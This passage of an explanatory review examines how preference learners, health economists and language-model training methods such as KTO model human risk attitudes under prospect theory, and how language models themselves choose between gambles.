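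If tests always revealed the truth, every doctor would make the same decisions and nobody could learn c from them. If a doctor treats patients when the probability is 21 per cent but not when it is 19 per cent, c must be about 0.2, so she considers a missed heart attack four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. Laidlaw and Russell prove that the number of decisions a learner needs is proportional to 1/(dε), where ε is the acceptable error in the estimate of c and d measures how common cases near the threshold are. If these cases are twice as common, the learner needs half as many decisions.

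The method can also work for some people who choose imperfectly, such as a doctor who ignores part of the medical record but uses the rest as well as possible. Laidlaw and Russell show that a learner can still find c if the information she ignores is known, and under further conditions even if it is unknown.

The most informative cases are probably also the hardest for the person to decide. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* contrasts its result, in an appendix, with earlier methods that choose questions people can answer easily. Easy questions may get more reliable answers, but a learner can't locate the threshold precisely without seeing decisions close to it.

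This assumes that the doctor takes probabilities at face value. If she instead weights them using the 1992 formula for losses, a 20 per cent chance of missing a heart attack gets a weight of 0.26, and an 80 per cent chance of treating unnecessarily gets 0.67. Her 20 per cent threshold then means that she considers a missed heart attack only about 2.6 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, not four times. Watching more of the same decisions would locate the threshold more precisely, but wouldn't show which ratio is correct. To determine that, the learner would need to see how the threshold moves when the harms change by a known amount, or know her weights from another source.

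### Choices from more than one person

Developers often pool choices from many people, which causes a problem even if each of them is perfectly consistent. Suppose three people compare these gambles:

- A is an even chance of $30 or $40.
- B is a 95 per cent chance of $39, and otherwise $20.
- C is a 37 per cent chance of $100, and otherwise nothing.

Suppose three people rank the same three gambles, A, B and C. One judges them by their worst outcome and ranks them A, B, C. Another judges them by their average outcome and ranks them B, C, A. The third judges them by their best outcome and ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Neither expected utility nor prospect theory can reproduce this cycle of majority preferences, whatever curves and weights the learner chooses.

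Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, analyse cycles like this in the training of language models. They split a reward model's error into the part that comes from treating different answers as the same and the part that comes from cycles that no reward function can fit. A more detailed representation of the answers reduces the first part but can expose more cycles. In experiments with synthetic data and three sets of real preferences, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

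Their work isn't about risk, but it suggests that a more detailed model of gambles won't necessarily help a learner that pools people with different risk attitudes. Fitting a separate model to each person would avoid the cycle, but the developer would then have to decide whose attitude to risk the system should follow when it acts for all of them.

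## Trials of inference methods that model risk attitudes

Health economists were adjusting people's answers for loss aversion and probability weighting years before robotics researchers did. They need to measure how good it is to live with a given illness, and one standard method is to ask people about a gamble.

The number is a weight, with 0 for being dead and 1 for full health. Multiplying it by a length of time gives quality-adjusted life years, which health services compare with the cost of a treatment. Ten years at a weight of 0.7 count as seven healthy years. In the **standard gamble**, a researcher asks someone to imagine living with a condition such as chronic back pain and being offered a treatment that restores full health with probability p and otherwise kills immediately. The researcher varies p until the person has no preference between the treatment and living with the pain.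 Under expected utility, the weight for life with back pain is then p, by the same reasoning that gave Marta's 40-minute journey a utility of 0.9.

### Correcting one answer

Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility*, proposed keeping expected utility as the decision rule but using prospect theory to interpret people's answers. They meant this for cases where nobody can resolve the biases by talking with the person again.

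Take someone who is indifferent at p = 0.9, and let U be the true weight for life with back pain. Her reference point is the back pain, since she gets that for certain if she refuses treatment. The treatment therefore offers a 90 per cent chance of gaining 1 − U and a 10 per cent chance of losing U. She is indifferent when

w⁺(0.9) × (1 − U) = λ × w⁻(0.1) × U

which gives

U = w⁺(0.9) / (w⁺(0.9) + λ × w⁻(0.1))

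With Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates, w⁺(0.9) is 0.712, w⁻(0.1) is 0.170 and λ is 2.25, so U is 0.65 instead of 0.90. Doctor, Bleichrodt and Lin (2008) reprint a table of corrections in *Health Utility Bias* that also lists 0.65.

The correction raises the value of curing her back pain for a year from 0.10 healthy years to 0.35, so a health service should be willing to pay three and a half times as much for the cure. For someone who answers 0.99, the corrected weight is 0.91 and the value of a cure rises ninefold. But that correction relies on the weight of a 1 per cent chance, where the 1992 formula is least reliable.

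The result also depends on the reference point. If the person compares everything with full health, all the outcomes are losses and λ cancels out. Correcting her answer of 0.9 then gives 1 − 0.170, or 0.83. *QALYs without bias?* (Lipman, Brouwer and Attema, 2019) notes that the usual formula holds only if people take the impaired state as their reference point, and cites earlier work suggesting that some people use full health.

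### Do the methods agree after correction?

Nobody knows the true weight for back pain, so researchers have mostly tested the correction by checking whether it makes different methods agree. Under expected utility, it shouldn't matter whether a researcher fixes the outcomes and varies the probability, or fixes the gamble and finds a sure outcome that is equally good. But the two procedures give systematically different utilities. Bleichrodt and colleagues found in an experiment that their correction removed the difference. They took the sizes of the biases from earlier work on prospect theory instead of choosing numbers to make the two methods match, which helps their case.

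Doctor and colleagues compared standard gambles with rating scales, on which people score each health state directly, without risk. Across 16 studies with 1,318 respondents, scores from the rating scales were 0.23 standard deviations lower. Correcting the gambles for probability weighting alone reduced the gap to 0.09. Also correcting for loss aversion and framing reduced it to 0.01, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

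Rating scales are a poor standard within any one study, because a person's score for a health state depends on which other states she is rating. Doctor and colleagues argue that these errors vary between studies and should largely cancel out across many of them. They accept that rating scales might have an undiscovered consistent bias. They corrected the average score in each study, so their result doesn't show that the correction works for an individual.

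Lipman and colleagues did measure individuals. They asked 97 students to value three health states with the standard gamble and with the **time trade-off**, in which people say how many years in full health would be as good as a longer period in poor health. They also used the trade-off method to measure each student's value curve for years of life, along with the student's loss aversion and probability weights. Then they corrected both sets of answers. These are the average weights for the mildest state, in which a person has slight problems with walking and usual activities and no others:

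| | Standard gamble | Time trade-off |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Correction using standard formulas for the curves | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Correction using the measured curves | 0.51 | 0.49 |

The difference between the methods remained significant for all three states with the standard formulas, but for none of them with the measured curves. So the form of the correction mattered, even though both versions assumed prospect theory.

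However, the corrected weights are hard to believe. Under them, a year with slight problems walking and doing everyday things is worth about half a healthy year, while the official Dutch weight for the same state is 0.876. The uncorrected weights were already below the official one, and the correction moved them further from it. Lipman and colleagues suggest that their young, healthy sample and the wording of their questions contributed to the low figures. The students' answers were also noisy, with 29 of the 97 giving at least one state a lower value than a state that was plainly no better.

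Agreement between methods is also an ambiguous test. Doctor and colleagues found that *uncorrected* time trade-offs matched the rating scales on average, and took this as a sign that the biases in that method mostly cancel. Van Osch, Wakker and colleagues (2004), in *Correcting Biases in Standard Gamble and Time Tradeoff Utilities*, argue instead that time trade-offs come out too high. Among Lipman's students, corrected gambles agreed with corrected time trade-offs at about 0.5, well below the uncorrected time trade-offs at 0.67. This can't settle the dispute, since a correction can make two methods agree either by removing the error from each or by leaving them with the same error.

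### Risk attitudes in inverse reinforcement learning

Unlike a health economist asking people questions, a robot that learns by watching them usually can't choose the odds they face or tell them what those odds are. Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017) developed a method for this situation in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, which extends a paper that Anirudha Majumdar, Singh and colleagues published earlier that year.

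They assume that a person scores uncertain costs with a **coherent risk measure**, a concept from finance. Such a measure must obey four rules:

- A cost that is never higher than another can't have a worse score.
- Adding a fixed amount to a cost adds the same amount to its score.
- Doubling every possible cost doubles the score.
- Two risks taken together never score worse than the sum of their separate scores.

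A theorem from 1999 shows that every measure of this kind is equivalent to taking the highest average loss across a set of probability distributions. The learner therefore has to infer which set the person uses.

For Marta's commute, the set reduces to one number, q, the highest chance of a jam that she allows for. The motorway takes 30 minutes, or 70 with a jam, so she scores it at 30 + 40q minutes. When she takes the 40-minute back road, the learner can conclude that q is at least 25 per cent. If roadworks lengthen the back road to 48 minutes and she switches to the motorway, q is at most 45 per cent. More choices would narrow the range further.

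This way of scoring doesn't distinguish caution about known odds from doubt about what the odds are. Singh and colleagues consider that an advantage, because drivers rarely know the odds. It's less useful in a value learner, since Marta needs different advice if she has simply overestimated the chance of a jam. The attitudes they set out to capture also range only from neutral to worst-case, which leaves out people who take risks to escape a loss, as Frank did on *Deal or No Deal*.

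In a test of the method, ten people played a driving game with a steering wheel and pedals. Each had to follow an erratic car as closely as possible without hitting it. From about a minute of driving per person, the method reproduced driving styles that ranged from very cautious to risk-neutral. It predicted people's driving better than a model that assumes they minimise average cost, especially when a collision was possible. This is useful evidence that attitudes to risk affect driving, though a model without them is fairly easy to beat.

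Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017), in *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, took the value curve from prospect theory instead. They built it into Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running score for each action in each situation. After every step, the algorithm calculates a surprise:

surprise = reward + discounted score of the best next action − old score

Ordinary Q-learning then moves the old score by a fraction of the surprise. Ratliff and Mazumdar apply the S-shaped curve to the surprise before updating the score, so a bad surprise can change the score more than an equally large good one.

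The effect is easiest to see if we leave out the curvature and treat each commute as a single step. Compared with the back road, the motorway saves Marta 10 minutes on four mornings in five and costs her 30 on the fifth. Ordinary Q-learning would settle on a score of 2 for the motorway, which is its average saving. If bad surprises count double, the score Q settles where the good and bad surprises balance:

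0.8 × (10 − Q) = 2 × 0.2 × (30 + Q)

Q is then about −3.3, and she takes the back road. Her reference point is what she has come to expect from the motorway, which is close to Kőszegi and Rabin's proposal. The model has no separate weighting function for probabilities.

The usual S-shaped curve is infinitely steep at the reference point, which makes the calculation slow and unstable. Ratliff and Mazumdar therefore shift each half slightly to make the slope finite, and prove that the scores then converge. They learn a person's curve by looking for the parameters that make her recorded actions most likely under the noisy-rational formula.

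The main test used real Uber prices and travel times from Washington, but simulated passengers. Every few minutes, a passenger decides whether to take a ride or wait, while the price moves between 1 and about 2.2 times the normal fare. At its highest, the price has a 45 per cent chance of falling by the next update, but the passenger becomes less satisfied the longer she waits. The learned models predicted the probability that a passenger would take a ride to within about one percentage point of the true value, on average.

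In another simulation, a robot moved around a grid according to a prospect-theory curve, and the learner fitted an exponential curve, which can't be S-shaped, to its behaviour. The error was more than three times as large as with the right kind of curve. But the wrong curve still predicted the robot's most likely route correctly, so checking only the route wouldn't have revealed the error.

Singh and colleagues object that Ratliff and Mazumdar's method requires the researcher to choose the form of the curve in advance, which is difficult in practice. The method also takes the rewards as given, which is a more serious limitation for value learning. It estimates how strongly a passenger reacts to gains and losses, but the researchers decide what counts as a gain.

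In 2020, Minae Kwon and colleagues used cumulative prospect theory to predict what people would do in a driving scenario and in a task where a person and a robot stacked cups together. In the stacking task, people could build an efficient tower that might fall or a slower, more stable one. The prospect-theory model predicted people's risky choices better than the noisy-rational model did, and a robot that used it worked more safely and efficiently with its partner. But the robot already knew how the game was scored, so it had to predict its partner's actions without having to learn what the partner wanted.

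### Learning the biases, and learning from them

All of these methods begin with a formula for the person's attitude to risk. In 2019 Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to avoid this by having a neural network learn how people turn rewards into plans, whatever their biases. They tested the method on simulated people moving around small grids. In one version, the network trained on tasks with known rewards, then used what it had learned to infer the rewards in other tasks. Another version started from the assumption that people are close to optimal. Both versions therefore needed information that behaviour alone doesn't provide, as Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies.

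Learning the biases could lead to better inferences than assuming the wrong ones. But the network planned only approximately, and replacing exact planning with an approximation reduced accuracy much more than learning the biases improved it. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, learners would need to combine some flexibility with some built-in knowledge of human biases.

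If a learner has the right model of someone's bias, the bias can be helpful. In *Human irrationality*, Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan use simulations to show that a person with a systematic bias could reveal more about her reward function than a perfectly rational person.

Marta's alley shows how this is possible. Suppose parking there saves her $50, the chance of a scrape is 1 per cent, and the learner knows only that a repair costs between $500 and $3,000. A rational person who cares about money would park there whatever the repair costs, because the risk costs her at most $30 on average, so the learner learns nothing from her choice. Under the assumptions used earlier for Marta, a 1 per cent chance of a loss counts for about 9 per cent of the loss. Marta therefore parks there only if the repair costs less than about $560, and when she refuses, the learner can rule out costs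 below that.

This doesn't happen with every question. If the alley saved only $10, a learner could tell from the rational person's choice whether the repair costs more than $1,000, but would learn nothing from Marta's, because she would refuse at every repair cost in the range. The advantage also requires the right model of the person. A learner that thought Marta was rational would infer from her refusal of the $50 saving that a repair costs over $5,000. In Chan and colleagues' simulations, a learner that assumed noisy rationality could do worse than one that ignored the person's behaviour and kept its initial guess.

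### A simulated robot among pedestrians

In *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a learner that infers both what a person values and how she responds to risk. In their setting, a robot has to get through corridors, doorways, junctions and open spaces without bothering or hitting anyone. They point out that researchers often ask people to compare two fixed paths, although a real robot can't be sure how the pedestrians around it will move.

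In each scene, the robot can go forward, slow down, stop or turn in various ways, with seven actions in total. The researchers simulated each action 50 times with randomly varying pedestrians, and described every run by five features. The simulated user's true reward is a weighted sum of these features:

| Feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| Smallest distance to a pedestrian | 0.10 |
| How far pedestrians had to deviate | −0.20 |
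| Progress towards the goal | 0.30 |
| Smoothness of the path | 0.05 |
| Number of collisions | −0.25 |

Each simulated user chooses between two actions according to the noisy-rational formula. Some users value an action by its expected utility. Others use cumulative prospect theory, with either Tversky and Kahneman's parameters or stronger ones (λ = 3, both curvature powers at 0.80, and more distorted probabilities).

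Tung and colleagues then trained two kinds of learner on the same comparisons. The expected-utility learner estimates only the five weights, while the prospect-theory learner estimates the weights and the user's risk parameters together. They scored the learners on new scenes by **regret**, which is how much worse the learner's chosen action is than the one the user would have chosen.

The learner whose model matched the users had the lower regret. When users followed expected utility, the prospect-theory learner could in principle have found the same answer as the expected-utility learner, since expected utility is a special case of its model, but it had more parameters to estimate from the same data. With both kinds of prospect-theory users, the prospect-theory learner's regret fell steadily as it saw more comparisons, while the expected-utility learner's stayed higher. Tung and colleagues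 attribute this to the expected-utility learner wrongly treating caution about rare collisions as a difference in what the user values, which is the mistake in the alley example.

Tung and colleagues rightly call this evidence preliminary. The users were computer programs, and the prospect-theory learner had the same formula that generated its users' choices. Real people don't follow that formula exactly, and other models fit many of them better. The experiment shows that a learner with the right model can choose better actions for such users than one that assumes expected utility, but it doesn't cover the case where both learners have the wrong model, as they would with people.

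The simulated users were also strongly biased. Tung and colleagues combined the 1992 parameters with a different weighting formula, Drazen Prelec's. If the parameters have their usual roles, a bad outcome that happens in one run out of 50 gets a weight of about 8 per cent, which loss aversion multiplies by 2.25. Before accounting for the curvature of the value function, the outcome counts for about nine times its probability with the milder users and 21 times with the stronger ones. Later estimates of loss aversion are mostly below 2.25, and Peterson and colleagues found much weaker probability weighting across thousands of ordinary gambles. The gap between the learners would probably be smaller with typical people, and the extra parameters might then not be worth the extra data they require.

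Two details of the set-up limit what the trial can show about rare accidents. First, with 50 runs per action, the smallest risk a user can see is 2 per cent, and an action that causes a collision once in a thousand runs would appear safe about 95 per cent of the time. Second, loss aversion applies to the total score of a run, so a run with a collision could still count as a gain if the robot had made enough progress, though most people would probably count the collision as a loss.

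Tung and colleagues suggest that a prospect-theory learner can separate values from risk attitudes, but low regret doesn't prove this, because it means only that the robot chooses actions the user would rate highly. They don't report how close the estimated weights were to the true ones. A robot could misjudge both how much a person hates collisions and how much they overweight small chances, and still get low regret if the errors cancelled out in the scenes it encountered. These errors would matter if the robot moved to a busier place where collisions were more likely.

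### What a trial with people would have to show

Tung and colleagues leave validation with human subjects to future work. Repeating their experiment with people would be a good start, but people have no known reward function, so nobody could calculate regret in the same way. A trial could instead measure how well each learner predicts new choices. Singh's and Kwon's experiments already suggest that a model with risk attitudes can do this better. There is still no evidence on whether people prefer what a corrected learner does when it acts for them.

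To find out, researchers would need to train different learners on the same person's choices, then look for situations where the learners would act differently from one another. Such situations may be uncommon, because an error like the one in Marta's alley appears only when the odds change.

The trial would also need at least three systems: an expected-utility learner and two that fit prospect theory but use the result differently. One of these two would choose as Marta would, including her loss aversion and probability weights, which is what Tung and colleagues reward. The other would use the corrected values in an ordinary expected-utility calculation, as Bleichrodt and colleagues proposed. If the chance of a scrape rose to one half, the expected-utility learner would park in the alley only to save more than about $4,500. The threshold would be $1,020 for the system that copied Marta and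 $500 for the one that corrected her, assuming the correcting system knew the repair cost.

Researchers could show Marta all three decisions, tell her the odds and the repair bill, and ask which system she would want to park her car. She might at first favour the one that chooses as she does, so they should ask again after she has seen what each policy costs her over a few hundred days of parking, and report both answers.

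## Prospect theory in the training and testing of language models

Some developers use parts of prospect theory to train chatbots. One such method, **Kahneman–Tversky Optimization** (KTO), trains a model on single answers that people have marked good or bad, for example with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proposes the method as an alternative to those that need people to compare two answers to the same prompt, because single marks are cheaper and more plentiful.

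They mostly compared it with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a 2023 method that learns from pairs of answers. DPO applies the noisy-rational formula directly to the chatbot, without fitting a separate reward function. It makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one, measured against a copy of the model from before this stage of training.

### How KTO works

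KTO needs a number for each answer, to play the part that money plays in a gamble. It uses

r = ln(probability of the answer now / probability of the answer before training)

If training has made an answer ten times as likely, r is about 2.3, and if a tenth as likely, about −2.3. The reference point z is the average r of the answers the model would now give. Calculating this exactly is slow, so Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it by pairing prompts with answers to other prompts and averaging r over those pairs.

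Each answer then has a value:

value of an answer marked good = g × σ(β(r − z))

value of an answer marked bad = b × σ(β(z − r))

Training raises the average value, so good answers become more likely and bad ones less likely. Making every answer in the training data more likely doesn't raise that average much, because the reference point z rises too.

The function σ is the one in the noisy-rational formula. It is S-shaped, like prospect theory's value function, but levels off at both ends. Ethayarajh and colleagues chose it because the exponent in prospect theory's function made training numerically unstable. Here β sets how quickly the curve levels off.

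The weights g and b replace the loss aversion parameter λ, but an answer marked good gets the weight g even when its r is below z, where prospect theory would apply λ. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge this, and say the weights would match λ only once training had moved every good answer above z and every bad one below it. Both weights are 1 by default, which means no loss aversion. KTO also leaves out probability weighting, on the grounds that people don't see the full range of answers a chatbot might have given.

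### How well it has done

In the original experiments, KTO generally matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. When the models had not first been trained on example answers, KTO did significantly better than DPO on Llama models with 7 and 30 billion parameters, but the two did not differ significantly on the Pythia models. Human judges preferred the answers of a KTO-trained Mistral 7B to existing reference answers 73 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for a DPO-trained version.

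KTO turned out not to need good and bad answers in pairs. Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded up to 90 per cent of the good answers in one dataset, which left most bad answers unpaired, and KTO still did better than DPO trained on all the data.

They also changed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. These are scores on school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and on a set of difficult reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard), for another model based on Mistral 7B:

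| Training method | Mathematics | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| Standard KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO with no reference point | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| KTO with a curve that is concave everywhere | 42.5 | 43.2 |
| KTO with a straight line | 42.0 | 6.1 |
| KTO with bad answers counting double | 47.0 | 30.5 |
| KTO with good answers counting double | 43.0 | 45.3 |

KTO wasn't better at everything. On a test of answering questions from a text, the same model scored 31.2 with KTO and 36.5 with DPO.

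These models are now old, and later work gives a less clear picture of how KTO compares with its rivals. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) found that its own method, EXPO, did better than KTO on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless answers. This is only modest evidence, because researchers often find that their own method wins. The paper also objects that KTO has an extra setting to tune and that its training procedure doesn't fully optimise its stated objective. *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (2025) found that several other methods are DPO in different notation, but that KTO is a distinct method.

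Other researchers have adopted KTO because of the data it accepts, a reason unrelated to attitudes to risk. *MR-Align* (2025), which trains models to be more factual, builds on KTO and describes it as robust when one label is much more common than the other. *Direct Image-to-Modern Vietnamese Translation of Han-Nom Manuscripts via Multimodal RLHF Preference Alignment* (2026), which covers old Vietnamese manuscripts, recommends KTO where bad examples are noisy, scarce or not paired with good ones.

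### Why KTO's success isn't evidence about raters

Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that methods like KTO work partly because they reflect human biases. They define a family of "human-aware losses", which includes KTO, DPO and a common reinforcement learning method called PPO. In their tests, DPO and a version of PPO did better than two methods outside the family, though the difference was significant only for models with at least 13 billion parameters. But other differences between the four methods may explain this result. The definition of the family has also become broader. The conference version of the paper, *Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization* (2024), required a value function that is concave for gains, but the revised version requires only that the function never decrease. A method can therefore now be "human-aware" without the curvature that prospect theory is known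 for.

A bigger problem is that the raters read finished answers with no stated probabilities, rather than choosing between gambles. Suppose Marta clicks "good" whenever an answer is better than she expected and "bad" whenever it is worse. If she is loss averse, with λ = 2.25, a worse answer bothers her 2.25 times as much as an equally large improvement pleases her, but she still clicks "bad". Changing the curvature of her value function doesn't change her clicks either, because it doesn't move the reference point. Her clicks would be the same with any λ and any curvature, so no training method could learn her attitude to risk from them.

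A simpler explanation for KTO's success is that it copes well with noisy and unbalanced data, and Ethayarajh and colleagues make much of this argument themselves. The logistic curve is nearly flat far from the reference point, so answers there have little effect on training. Suppose someone clicks "good" by mistake on a terrible answer, and the model has already learned to avoid such answers, so that β(r − z) is −5. The mistaken click then has about 1/38 of the effect of a click on an answer at the reference point. With the curve that is concave everywhere, it would have about twice the effect. So the table's comparison of these curves is at least as good evidence that the S-shape limits the effect of mistakes as it is that the S-shape describes people.

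KTO also handles disagreement between raters differently from DPO. Suppose 60 per cent of raters prefer answer A to answer B and 40 per cent prefer B, with β at 0.1. DPO's best solution makes A about 58 times more likely relative to B than it was before training. If the original model gave B 100 times as often as A, the trained model will still give B more often. KTO with equal weights keeps pushing the model towards A. This may be useful in a chatbot, but Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that favouring the majority in this way conflicts with many theories of fairness.

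The best settings for the weights are also hard to reconcile with loss aversion. Making bad answers count double is the closest setting in the table to a typical human λ, and it reduced the reasoning score from 52.6 to 30.5. Ethayarajh and colleagues generally recommend weights that make all the good answers together count 1 to 1.5 times as much as all the bad ones together. They suggest that most benchmarks reward producing good answers more than avoiding bad ones, and that giving bad answers more weight might work better for preventing toxic language. This is a sensible way to choose the weights, but it depends on the task, not on how the raters feel about losses.

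Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, adapted the same type of loss function to simulated control tasks, using labels that marked short stretches of behaviour as safe or unsafe. They present their two weights as reflecting loss aversion, but set them from the ratio of safe to unsafe examples. If safe examples were ten times as common, making the two groups count equally would require giving each unsafe example ten times the weight of each safe one. Collecting more unsafe examples would lower that weight, even if people's attitudes to danger stayed the same.

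Ethayarajh and colleagues accept that a value function for monetary gambles almost certainly differs from the way people judge text. A real test would have to offer raters gambles over answers, such as a choice between a dull but correct answer for certain and an 80 per cent chance of an excellent answer with a 20 per cent chance of a wrong one.

### Risk attitudes in language models' own choices

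Researchers have also given language models the kinds of gambles that psychologists give to people. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) had nine chatbots choose between sure amounts and even-chance gambles with gains and losses of up to £12. Five of them (GPT-5.2, GPT-5-nano, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2.5) took the gamble at least 94 per cent of the time when it paid more on average than the sure amount, and at most 10 per cent of the time when it paid less. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was somewhat less consistent in choosing the option that paid more on average.

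Prospect theory was still the best-fitting model for eight of the nine chatbots. It could account for their occasional departures from the averages and for most of them taking the sure amount when the averages were equal. But the estimates of λ were only 0.88 to 1.59, compared with an average of nearly 2 in studies of people, so the good fit didn't mean that the chatbots chose as people do.

Marks and Vollberg also asked the models to rate how each gain or loss would feel, from −50 to +50. When Gemini 3 Flash rated one amount at a time, it gave large gains an average of about 50 and equally large losses about −25, the opposite of loss aversion. When GPT-5-nano and Kimi K2.5 rated the amounts separately, doubling an amount raised the fitted rating by only 12 to 15 per cent. When they rated all the amounts together, doubling an amount raised the rating by 83 to 97 per cent, close to the 100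 per cent that a straight line would give. The same model can therefore appear to have a sharply curved value function or a nearly straight one, depending on how many questions are in the prompt.

Choices under risk also vary with the type of model. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models with 360 people on variations of three basic choices. Models trained to reason at length, including GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, closely matched the choices that would maximize the average payout, with correlations of 0.86 to 1. More conversational models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, had correlations below 0.5 and often changed their choices when the options appeared in a different order or as losses instead of gains. Comparisons between versions of the same open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning causes much of the difference.

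Ge and colleagues also faced an identification problem. When every outcome is a loss, doubling λ has exactly the same effect on choices as doubling β in the noisy-rational formula, so a model that seems loss-averse may only be choosing more consistently. They therefore mainly used a version of prospect theory that replaces λ and the single β with separate values of β for gains and losses.

### Changing the wording

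If a fitted λ measures something stable in a model, it should stay the same when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* by asking seven models about 35 pairs of gambles, 256 times per pair. With numerical probabilities, prospect theory didn't fit Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen2.5 14B well enough to be useful. Estimates of λ across the seven models ranged from 0.01 to 4.

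They then worked out which probability each model treated as equivalent to phrases such as "highly likely", and replaced the numbers with matching phrases. The curvature of the value function mostly stayed about the same, but loss aversion and probability weighting changed considerably. Larger models were more stable, though not completely.

The instructions probably also affected these results. Wang and colleagues told GPT-5-Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash not to calculate expected values, because they wanted quick, intuitive answers like those in classic experiments. This makes it hard to say whether GPT-5-Mini's λ of 4 reflects the model itself or its attempt to follow an unusual instruction.

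Payne (2025), in *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk*, thinks that models pick up prospect theory's biases from human language. He gave five models a range of scenarios, then presented the same decisions as pure mathematics. He thinks the description of a scenario can affect how much risk a model takes, in addition to the effect of presenting outcomes as gains or losses. This would help explain why the loss-aversion coefficient λ changes with the wording, but it would also mean that a λ estimated in one scenario may not apply to another.

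### Do models follow expected utility?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked at a much wider range of outcomes than money. They asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, drawing the pairs from a set of 500 that included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the right to own property. They fitted a utility to each outcome using a close variant of the noisy-rational formula in which each outcome also has its own amount of noise.

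Researchers tested whether language models follow expected utility theory by including gambles among the options the models compared. If a model gives $100 a utility of 2 and nothing a utility of 0, it should give an even chance of $100 or nothing a utility of 1. The average difference between a gamble's utility and this expected value was smaller in models that scored higher on a general knowledge test. The same was true of uncertain events with no stated odds. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election should equal the average utility of the possible Democratic winners, weighted by their chances.

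This is evidence that more capable models come closer to expected utility, which fits what Ge and colleagues found in reasoning models. But a small average error doesn't rule out prospect theory. With Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, the even chance of $100 would have a value of 0.84, an error of only 0.16. The models also rarely had cyclic preferences, but this doesn't count against prospect theory, which doesn't produce them either.

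More recent studies raise doubts about how much these utilities explain. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. The utilities correctly predicted 94 per cent of choices that hadn't been used to fit them, yet the paper reports a gap between the models' utilities and their behaviour. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that models rank countries differently depending on the setting in which a developer deploys them. Mazeika and colleagues had estimated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, but such an exchange rate isn't a fixed property of a model if the setting can change it.

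A model's choices under uncertainty may be more informative about its preferences than its answers to direct questions. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) estimated models' preferences from their choices between actions with uncertain outcomes, and found that these estimates described the models' later actions much better than their stated preferences did.

Even so, a curve that predicts a model's choices doesn't establish what the model values. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument that many combinations of values and decision rules produce the same choices applies to machines as well as people. GPT-5.1 also receives no money when it wins a gamble, and it may treat the question as a mathematics exercise, in which case a straight value function shows only that it can calculate an average. Another model may be imitating the human answers in its training data.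 To make a stronger case, researchers would need to show that a curve fitted in one setting predicts what the model does in others, including tasks where its actions have consequences and the prompt doesn't mention gambling.

### Language models as substitutes for people

The results from Ge and colleagues suggest that language models would be poor substitutes for people in studies of risk, though they are much cheaper than human participants. Among leading models, the highest correlation with people's choices was only 0.42, for Claude Haiku 4.5. When the researchers replaced stated odds with a list of past payouts, the leading models moved away from maximising the average payout, while people moved towards it. Three basic choices are a small sample, and the researchers picked ones where people tend not to maximise the average payout, but those are the most important choices to get right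 in a study of risk attitudes.

More capable models may be worse substitutes for human participants. If training in mathematical reasoning makes models more likely to choose the option with the highest average payout, a researcher who used the most capable models in place of people might conclude that people rarely show the patterns prospect theory describes.

Giving a model a description of a person doesn't solve the problem. In *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, Liu, Yang and Tam (2025) gave two small models, Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B, descriptions of 400 imaginary people. When they asked Llama directly about each person's attitude to risk, it gave a stereotype, calling 94.5 per cent of the women risk-averse but only 24.5 per cent of the men. When they asked it to choose between gambles as each person would, it gave almost the same answers for everyone. The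 fitted λ was 0.49 for women and 0.52 for men, so both groups supposedly cared about twice as much about gains as about losses.

Liu and colleagues then trained models to match each person's risk attitude more closely, and report that this worked. However, they got the target attitudes by asking a model the same direct question as before, and another language model had written the descriptions. The trained models may therefore have succeeded by learning to apply the stereotype more consistently.

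Small models from 2024 may be unusually bad at this, but newer work has found related problems. Some systems ask a language model to turn a person's description of what they want into numerical utilities, which another program then uses to make decisions. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) concluded that such judgements don't fit a single stable scale in dollars. Centaur predicts people much better, but it had to be trained on millions of real human choices first.

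If Marta's navigation app used a model like Llama to infer her attitude to risk from a description of a woman in her thirties who drives to work, the model would probably classify her as risk-averse, and the app would route her away from the motorway. The app would then record her trips along the back road and could easily count them as evidence of what she wants, even though she was following its advice.

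## Philosophical arguments: should an AI system correct, copy or ignore human risk attitudes?

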